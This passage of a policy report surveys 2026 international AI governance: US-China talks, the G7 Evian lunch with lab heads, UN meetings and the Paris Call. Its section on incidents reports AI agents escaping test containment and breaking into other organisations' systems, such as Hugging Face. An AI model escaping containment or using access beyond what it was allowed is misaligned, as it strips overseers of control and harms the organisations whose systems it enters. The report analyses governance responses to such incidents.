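Accounts of what went wrong in Geneva differ. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Asia Society, both sides relied on generalists from diplomacy and national security. Either way, the delegates did not come from institutions with authority over frontier models and the ability to test them.

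Trump and Xi revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US at first issued no matching statement.

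Bessent led the American side because Trump had already put him in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the dialogue. The Treasury is not usually a leading agency on AI, and Asia Society expected his small staff to struggle to coordinate the many other agencies that wanted to take part. His counterpart, He Lifeng, also came from the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism".

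The arrangement gives the AI talks direct access to both leaders. It also ties the talks to trade, so a quarrel over tariffs could stop them. Neither CAISI nor CnAISDA leads the talks, although any exchange on testing would depend on people who test models.

### What the governments agreed in September

Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, four days before the leaders' talks. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The headline of Sedensky's (2026) Fortune article the next day, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, attributed the proposal to both countries, although Bessent had described it as American. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the same day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The two sides kept chip export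 controls out of the proposal.

Both governments settled the matter after the visit. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese list of eight outcomes, has the same three points on AI as the American fact sheet:

- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI;
- a further round of that dialogue in November;
- a communication channel for AI incidents.

The two governments described their agreement differently, and may not have agreed on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese list uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. The difference is harmless in a press release, but the two governments will need a common vocabulary to decide what each must report.

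The announcements did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company's computers during a test, China would want to know at once, but the published agreement leaves unclear whether the United States would have to warn it, or how soon. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

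The channel connects governments, and Xinhua's list has no provision for American and Chinese laboratories to share threat information directly, an idea that had come up around the talks. This leaves a gap because a laboratory usually learns of an incident first, and its government can pass on only what the laboratory reports or officials discover themselves. Direct sharing would be faster, but a description of an attack can help a competitor or hostile state repeat it. Asia Society thinks any agreement will need some way to bring in the laboratories' knowledge, along with CAISI's and CnAISDA's.

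The leaders seemed to agree less on the dialogue's purpose. According to the Chinese account of their meeting, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should keep AI under human control. In the same account, Trump called for more dialogue and cooperation. But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

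### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Such an exchange would overlap closely with the Network's work, so China could discuss testing with the United States without joining the Network.

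The main result Bessent announced from Shenzhen was that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is wider than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how much wider is unclear because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Under the narrower wording, an AI system could still choose targets on its own in a small operation. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

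Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. On his return, Bessent spoke about the leaders' agreement and chips, and did not report any exchange of testing methods. At the same meeting in Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

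### Should China be in the room?

Governments have now tried three approaches to membership. The Network is a small group of mostly allied states, WAICO is open to countries that small groups leave out, and the American channel has two members.

Supporters of small groups argue that safety testing depends on trust, because institutes that compare tests for hacking or weapons-making need to share material that could help an attacker. Allies already have rules for handling secrets. Some American critics of talks with China, whose views Kimmel sets out, add that Beijing has an incentive to negotiate slowly and concede little. They point to its record on earlier cyber and trade promises, and to Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones. They also doubt that the two governments mean the same thing by safety. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable",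 he may mean protecting China's technology from foreigners as much as protecting users from a model.

The first argument is strong for the most sensitive tests but weak as a reason to exclude China from everything the Network does. The Network's first guidance advises evaluators to repeat each question and record their settings, which reveals nothing sensitive. MacCarthy and Schonander, who call China's exclusion unfortunate, note that almost all Chinese models are open source, so people in the Network's own countries can download them even if China is excluded.

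China's critics are right that its promises may be hard to enforce. Kimmel replies that this is a reason to choose topics carefully. The two governments will never agree on censorship, for example, but neither wants a terrorist group to use a model to make a biological weapon. Officials can share what they know about that danger even if they don't much trust each other's intentions.

The case for universal membership, by contrast, rests on fairness. As Guterres said in Shanghai, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." At a summit, a country without a laboratory can do little more than endorse the host's text, but in WAICO it can be a founding member. But membership of a forum gives a country influence only over that forum's decisions. If WAICO's known members agreed on strict rules, those rules would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic, whose home government rejects global governance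 of AI altogether.

Supporters of a two-party channel between the United States and China base their case on where AI models are developed. 杨 (2026), in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*, quotes Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, who expects the talks to give global AI governance "twin-engine" leadership. Former American officials have made the more self-interested argument that the talks can show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China can learn the same about the United States.

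Even supporters disagree about how much to attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the two governments could build a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious. They wanted experts to exchange methods regularly, with each side adopting what it found useful and neither asking for anything in return. Within three months the governments agreed to a crisis channel like the one Triolo described, but without the red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander were too pessimistic about the channel, but the lack of red lines supports their view that the governments were not ready to negotiate limits.

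Such channels have failed during past disputes. In 2022, China suspended several military and climate talks because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI incident that embarrassed either government could tempt it to stay silent in the same way.

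A two-party channel also leaves other countries dependent on the United States and China for warnings. The Chinese list of outcomes does not include a promise to pass warnings on to third countries. George Chen of The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow.

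## The G7 and the United Nations hear the laboratories, June–September 2026

In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments to help control the technology their companies were building, first at a lunch with G7 leaders in Evian, France, on 17 June and then in a briefing to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In July the UN also opened a much broader discussion of AI governance in Geneva. None of the three meetings produced a text for companies to sign.

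### The lunch at Evian

*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes the lunch as the first time the heads of several AI companies had attended a working session with G7 leaders. WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, names most of the guests, and Modern Ghana's *G7 leaders back tougher stance on Russia* adds the name of Mistral's representative.

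| Home country | Companies at the lunch |
|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Alexandr Wang), OpenAI (Sam Altman) |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), Synthesia |
| Canada | Cohere (Aidan Gomez) |
| France | Mistral AI (Arthur Mensch) |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | Domyn |
| Japan | Sakana AI |

One Indian company also took part, according to Bitter, but no Chinese company did. Several of the guests ran companies well behind the frontier, and Bitter thinks the organisers chose them to show that every G7 country wanted its own AI industry.

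The summit's official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, but a dispute over access dominated discussion. On 12 June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide to comply, although it did not think the security concern justified the order. America's closest allies arrived in Evian having just lost access to two of the best models available. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist".

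Macron wanted to regain access to Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he had discussed options with Amodei and was due to meet executives from Meta and OpenAI separately. The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use advanced American models (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). Macron, as host, was in an awkward position because he was asking the companies for a favour on the same day he wanted to discuss regulating them.

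Altman asked the leaders for an "international forum" that would set globally accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of what models can do and give countries a place to cooperate. The forum he described in Evian would have had no power to slow AI development. OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog shortly before the summit, Gizmodo reported. Anthropic had gone further and said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible, because it had internal evidence that models were becoming able to train their own successors.

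Gomez told the Associated Press that the guests had discussed several proposals for working together on regulation. "I think the consensus was we need something," he said.

### What the G7 wrote down

*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026) lists nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none on frontier AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on the subject. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another.

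The paragraph does not mention testing before release, thresholds or the national institutes, and in it the leaders ask the laboratories only to join a discussion about finance. Three years earlier, the G7 had published a code with eleven actions for developers. The leaders were more demanding in a separate statement on minors. They called on technology firms to provide "safe, secure and age-appropriate experiences", and all five guest countries supported the statement, according to the G7 Research Group.

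Bitter views the summit more favorably, arguing that its digital commitments were few but substantial. He cites an agreement on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. However, the paragraph on frontier models does not include that wording, and someone would still have to write the standards.

Macron said the leaders had also agreed to build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, which would set common standards for frontier models and share information on security. Ministers were to finish the work in September. He said the platform was partly meant to keep powerful models from authoritarian regimes, which ruled out China as a member. But the only public record of the agreement is Macron's account at a press conference. The leaders' text does not include it, so the other six governments could easily disregard it.

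### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Unlike the G7, the Dialogue is open to every UN member state. Companies, researchers and civil society groups may join the discussions as "stakeholders", the UN's term for participants who are not governments. Staff of a national AI safety institute would normally come with their government's delegation, since institutes have no category of their own.

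The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, called there for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026)). Switzerland had an interest in a good start because it will host the next leaders' summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

The Dialogue cannot make rules for states or companies. Its two co-chairs published a closing summary in September, which did not need anyone's agreement. They recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers nearly everything governments would have to settle before they could jointly regulate a laboratory.

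Governments have given the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, a harder task. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, explains that the new co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review in September 2027 of the Global Digital Compact, a broader UN agreement on technology. The consultations will be between governments, so companies can argue their case at the Dialogue but will not take part in approving the result.

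### How the UN chooses its scientists

The Scientific Panel has forty members. Anyone with suitable expertise can answer an open call for candidates. The UN secretary-general then recommends a list, taking regional and gender balance into account, and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years. They do not represent their governments or employers, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over US opposition.

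For the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, each government simply names its own expert. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel.

The panel released a preliminary report in July and must present its findings at every Dialogue. It is meant to supply evidence and leave policy to governments. The panel and the Dialogue cover only civilian uses of AI, and neither can order a company to hand over a model or incident records. Panel members therefore have to rely on what laboratories publish, what outside testers find and what their contacts will tell them.

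### The incidents that changed the agenda

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI agents escaped the computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. These were examples of loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it.

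Until then, diplomats had discussed loss of control mainly as a forecast. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that France called the Security Council meeting because of the incidents, which had occurred despite the companies' promises to make their models more secure. France held the Council's rotating presidency in September and could set the agenda. Barrot added that governments knew only about the incidents they had been told about, and would be naive to think there were no others.

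Employees of several rival AI companies also asked Washington to support international work on ways to "pace" AI development, in a statement that Fortune (2026) reported in July. They were particularly worried about systems that design their successors faster than people can understand them. They wanted governments to have the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

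### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 22 September, the day before the Council met, the Dutch government published a joint statement signed by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, but by no companies. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, is listed first, followed by the president and prime minister of Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also names the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain.

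The signatories point to AI systems that had recently escaped safety tests and entered real computer systems without permission. They make demands of three groups:

- AI companies should adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory tests before release, and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific advice and trustworthy evaluations.
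- UN member states should build on existing bodies and consider creating a new one, which would set standards, verify that developers follow them, and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

This is far more than the companies promised in Seoul, where each kept control of its own tests and thresholds. The Call would make testing compulsory and have states agree on thresholds together, an idea that ministers had raised in 2024 and then let lapse. The proposed international body would also check compliance, which Altman had left out of his forum.

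The weak point is the list of signatories, which Stanciuc notes does not include Britain, China, France, India, Japan or the United States. Among the signatories she names, only Canada is home to a company that signed the Seoul commitments. Norway and Finland can ask OpenAI to accept mandatory tests, but they cannot make the United States require them. The European Commission has more influence because it already enforces the AI Act against companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based.

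It is odd that Britain and France were absent, since both governments were calling for international rules that same week. Each had its own initiative. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and France sponsored the Paris Call in November. As a result, governments that broadly agreed on the danger were splitting their support among several texts.

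### The Council's earlier meetings on AI

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024 at the request of the United States (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025)). South Korea organised a debate in September 2025, for which the announced briefers were António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and two academics, Yejin Choi of Stanford University and Bengio (Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). The Council also held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, three weeks before the French meeting (Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*).

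Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the first of these meetings, in 2023. He told the Council that the few large companies leading AI development could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems nobody yet understood. Lederer (2023), in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, reported that Clark thought the most useful step was to develop tests for dangerous abilities, misuse and safety flaws. Later that year, governments began founding institutes to develop such tests.

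The companies had given the same message before 2026, but the rank of the speakers, the evidence they had to explain, and the subject of the meeting had changed. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Security Council Report, notes that this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

### What the briefers proposed

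Altman spoke in the chamber, while Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. All three were briefers, as was Bengio. As reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), their proposals overlapped on incidents and differed on almost everything else. Stanciuc's report is the source for Bengio's call for licences.

| Briefer | Standards and limits | Incidents |
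|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; no company should build a system without strong evidence that it can keep it safe | Fast, accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Common tests for misuse and loss of control; ways for states to verify commitments; narrow bans, such as on using AI to make biological weapons | Notification of incidents that matter to global security |
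| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Stronger global standards for monitoring; wider use of open-source AI | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did |
| Yoshua Bengio, scientist | Licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A common definition of an incident and a shared reporting system |

All four wanted governments to hear about incidents sooner, but even this would take some negotiation. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack covers about 17,600 actions over five days. A record that full would help other companies defend themselves, but it could also teach an attacker how to repeat the break-in. Delangue still wanted sharing to be compulsory, arguing that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely out of public view.

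Altman's rule about evidence has the same weakness as the central Seoul promise unless someone outside the company judges the evidence, even though it sounds like the strictest limit in the table. The kind of licence Bengio proposed would settle who decides, because a developer would need permission before going ahead. Under Amodei's plan, which falls between the two, states could check what a model can do and whether a company or country was keeping its word, but the checks would only matter if governments had first agreed on something to verify.

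Amodei suggested starting with agreements narrow enough for every country to support, and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is a sensible candidate. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits states from developing these weapons by any means, so the new part would be controls that prevent models from helping terrorists and other private users develop them.

Delangue disagreed with the others about the main danger. According to Xinhua, he worried most about unequal access to powerful AI, which could favour attackers over defenders and put a handful of companies or countries ahead of the rest. He also warned against basing policy on frightening stories and science-fiction imagery. He proposed wider use of open-source AI, which would spread power and also benefit Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models. Altman and Amodei also wanted to prevent any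 single company or country from controlling AI, but their companies keep their best models closed.

### How governments answered

The central request of American AI executives was that governments set limits on them. The US government, which was best placed to do so, publicly refused. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new structures of global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He instead offered allies a share of the technology's benefits.

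Fu Cong, China's ambassador, wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", opposed forcing countries to choose sides, and promoted open-source models, which are China's speciality. His position was closer than America's to that of the people asking for rules. But he also said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, a freedom that would be hard to reconcile with strict international limits on which models developers may release.

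In the Security Council's debate of December 2024, Russia had warned against imposing rules and norms led by the West (United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*). Standards drafted mostly by American laboratories and Western institutes would invite the same objection.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave the warmest response. He told the Council that the executives were saying the world could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards through the G20. Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and thought the international community must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom.

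Lewis Brown, Liberia's ambassador, responded to an objection that the Council should leave AI to other parts of the UN. He said that any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council". He wanted the Council to act before a crisis, while avoiding both too much regulation and too little.

Press accounts of the meeting mention no resolution or joint statement. The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States, like the other four permanent members, can veto them. Kratsios's speech therefore made a binding resolution on frontier AI very unlikely, whatever the other fourteen members thought. In October, Barrot called the meeting the first stage of a regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible. His claim that it would take time is easier to believe than his claim that it was irreversible,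 given that Washington and Beijing had chosen to deal with AI incidents through their own channel.

### Should companies have a seat?

Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that elected governments should shape them, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Few of his critics would disagree, but they differ over how much influence the laboratories should have while governments are deciding.

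The practical argument for inviting companies is that they have information governments lack. Barrot's admission that France knew only of reported incidents is good evidence for this. The argument applies to victims as well as developers, and Delangue was useful to the Council mainly because his company had been a victim. A public briefing also puts statements on the record. When a chief executive tells the Security Council that nobody should build a system without strong evidence of its safety, governments can later ask to see that evidence for the executive's own models.

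Bengio criticized the companies most sharply. He said they admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their explanation that competition leaves them no choice. He said they had claimed they would slow down if they could, and argued that they can.

The explanation matters for the question of seats because it favours one kind of rule. If no laboratory can slow down alone, the answer is an international agreement, which may take years, and the laboratories can keep building in the meantime. Bengio believes each laboratory can slow down now, in which case a government could reasonably demand it at once. The companies are probably right that a single cautious laboratory would lose ground to its rivals, but losing ground is different from being unable to stop. A laboratory that warns of a risk to humanity has also accepted that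 some losses would be worse than losing market share.

Some people suspect that the warnings are meant to advertise the models' power. Bengio told the Council that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour, which is a better answer than a company executive could have given. A related worry is that companies already make decisions that belong to governments. UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, described how Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model and chosen around 40 technology firms and other institutions to receive it, with "no government mandate" and no international oversight. The American order in June showed that a government could take over such a decision, but it gave foreign governments even less say.

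More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). None of the executives' proposals reported from the Council went that far. The executives asked for standards, verification and reporting, all of which would let their companies continue working on frontier AI.

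Neither the Evian nor the New York meeting produced rules for the companies, so it is hard to show that they shaped rules in their favour. Their influence on the choice of subjects is easier to see. At both meetings, laboratory leaders described the problem and suggested the remedies. Press accounts named no speaker from a national AI safety institute, though these institutes have no products to sell and have tested some of the laboratories' models.

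## The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face joined governments in Paris in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, less than seven weeks after the companies' heads had briefed the UN Security Council. It is the first text in this series that heads of government and frontier laboratories signed together. The companies promised, among other things, to be able to shut down their models. The signatories did not agree on how dangerous a model would have to be before it was shut down.

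### The meeting at the Élysée

President Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part, some in the room and many by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists representatives of the UN and the OECD, the heads of seven AI companies, researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and civil society groups. French officials presented the meeting as a continuation of the lunch with G7 leaders at Evian in June.

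The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States was the only national government on the Élysée's list of participants that did not sign. France and the countries of all eight visiting leaders signed, although three of the eight (Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone) are missing from the first published list of signatories.

The German news agency dpa, in a report carried by Al Bayan (2026), said the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union. The absence is notable because the EU already regulates companies that offer their models in Europe. Finland, France and the Netherlands belong to the EU but cannot sign for it.

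Macron wrote afterwards, in a post that Stanciuc reproduced in French, that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities. This was an overstatement, because Bessent's government did not sign.

### Two lists of signatories

The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of endorsers within a day of each other. The Canadian list came first, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), with a note that the declaration "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated".

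| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face. Others: Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada), Synthesia (United Kingdom), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) | The same, without Sakana AI |
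| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | None |

Many press reports used the first list, so readers will often see a total of six states and ten companies. The Dutch list is the better guide to which governments signed, because it came later and fits the Élysée's account of who attended. It is less reliable on other signatories. It omits the four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation, LawZero. It also leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose head was at the meeting, without explanation. The company may have withdrawn, or one of the lists may contain a mistake.

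The wording changed too. In the Canadian copy, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that sentence, but the word does not appear in any of the promises that follow.

Eight of the ten companies on the first list of signatories were among the ten that press reports named at the Evian lunch. The other two signatories are Microsoft and Hugging Face. Press reports also named Google DeepMind and Meta at the lunch, but neither is on the list. The lunch explains why companies such as Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, signed a declaration about frontier models. The OpenAI and Anthropic signatures matter far more for the risks the declaration covers.

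### Who did not sign

Google and Meta are the most important companies missing from the Paris Call. The published lists do not explain why. Both signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord of September 2026 and joined the New Delhi commitments, so neither can object to voluntary promises in general. Their absence limits what the other companies can achieve. For example, a common method of testing frontier models will be much less useful if Google DeepMind keeps using its own.

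Only five of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul also signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, Samsung, Naver and the two Seoul signatories from the United Arab Emirates did not sign in Paris, nor did any Chinese company.

**The United States and China.** Bessent's attendance suggests the American government was interested in the subject. The next day he described an exchange of testing methods with China, which is close to what the Paris signatories want to do together. The American government apparently prefers to do this with one rival, through a channel it controls. At the Security Council, it had already rejected new global governance structures.

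China was not on the Élysée's list of participants. Its absence is unsurprising, since the platform for frontier AI that Macron had announced in June was for democracies only. He did not apply that test strictly in November, however, as the participants included Bahrain, a monarchy whose king holds most of the power.

Of the Network's ten members, Canada, France, Japan and Britain signed the Call, while Australia, the European Union, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States did not. The signatories still gave the Network a role in their plans, so they are relying on it even though most of its members have not promised to help.

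Australia, Singapore and the European Commission surprisingly did not sign the Paris Call, although in September they had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asked for compulsory tests before release. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. In Paris they accepted weaker language than in September, and in return got the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic. France had not signed the September appeal, an absence that Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned in its headline, but it then sponsored the Paris Call, which cites the appeal as groundwork.

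Britain's signature is easier to understand. It had refused to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025, partly because the text did too little on national security. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told the BBC at the time that the refusal risked damaging the country's "hard-won credibility" on AI safety. The 2026 text deals directly with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so Britain could sign it without abandoning that objection.

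### What the signatories promised

In some places the signatories "commit", which is a promise, but in others they only "recognize" or "acknowledge", which does not oblige them to act.

| Subject | Who makes the promise | Verb | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers, developers | "committed to establishing" | "Building on existing frameworks"; no date |
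| Publishing test findings | All signatories | "agree to publish" | "Non-sensitive" findings only |
| Obeying safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure" | Standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No particular law |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No date or audience |
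| Outside evaluation | Developers | "commit to … support" | "Where appropriate", and in line with existing arrangements |
| Ability to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | Operations "within their control" |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge" | No action required |
| Internal governance | Developers | "recognize"; "committed to working on" | No date or minimum standard |
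| Sharing information on incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" | Existing arrangements; a new one only to explore |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | "commit to offer" | "Systemic risks", on "reasonable grounds" |

#### Testing and publication

The signatories want a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards and tools. They give priority to the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that act outside human control. If they succeed, a government could compare OpenAI's evaluation results with Mistral's, which is difficult when each company designs its own tests. But nobody has the job of writing the framework, and there is no deadline. A company could also argue that its current safety framework is one of the "existing frameworks" the new one should build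 on, and change very little.

The plan to publish findings in a standard format is more concrete. In the Network's first joint test, three institutes got different scores from the same model when they set up the test differently. A reader who saw only one score would not know how the set-up had affected it. A standard format could require testers to report their set-up.

Signatories also agreed to create a public repository but left its contents open. It "could" hold testing tools, protocols for attacking models, and the results of risk assessments and stress tests. As in Seoul, each publisher decides what is too sensitive to share, so a company could publish its results on ordinary coding tasks and withhold those that show a serious danger. Outsiders will still be able to see whether the repository exists, who has put results in it, and which models are missing.

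#### Standards and outside evaluators

The Call's strongest language is on safety standards and, read alone, sounds like regulation. All the signatories commit to "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with standards that national authorities have established or recognised. They also commit to oversight by those authorities and to independent outside evaluation.

The commitment depends on a national authority having set or recognised standards, because otherwise a company has nothing to comply with. Where the law already sets standards, as in the EU, companies must comply whether or not they signed. Four of the nine companies on the Dutch list are American, and the US government did not sign. Only three (Cohere, Mistral AI and Synthesia) come from countries that did.

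The word "recognized" could make the promise more useful. If the British government formally recognised testing methods written by the Network, the methods would still be voluntary in law, but every signatory company would have promised to follow them strictly, at least for models it offered in Britain. A government could recognise methods more quickly than it could pass a law.

Developers make a separate, much weaker promise to support tests by "qualified independent evaluators". They must do so only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could say that refusing is its existing practice. One whose government objected to foreign testing, as the White House briefly did in September 2026, could say it was respecting existing arrangements.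 These qualifiers are hard to reconcile with the earlier promise of independent evaluation, and a reluctant company would naturally rely on the weaker passage.

The promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such qualifier. It also does not specify a level of detail, so a company could satisfy it with the kind of summary that leading laboratories already publish when they release a model. The word "known" creates a small incentive not to test, because a developer that never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have no known risk of that kind to disclose.

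#### The ability to shut models down

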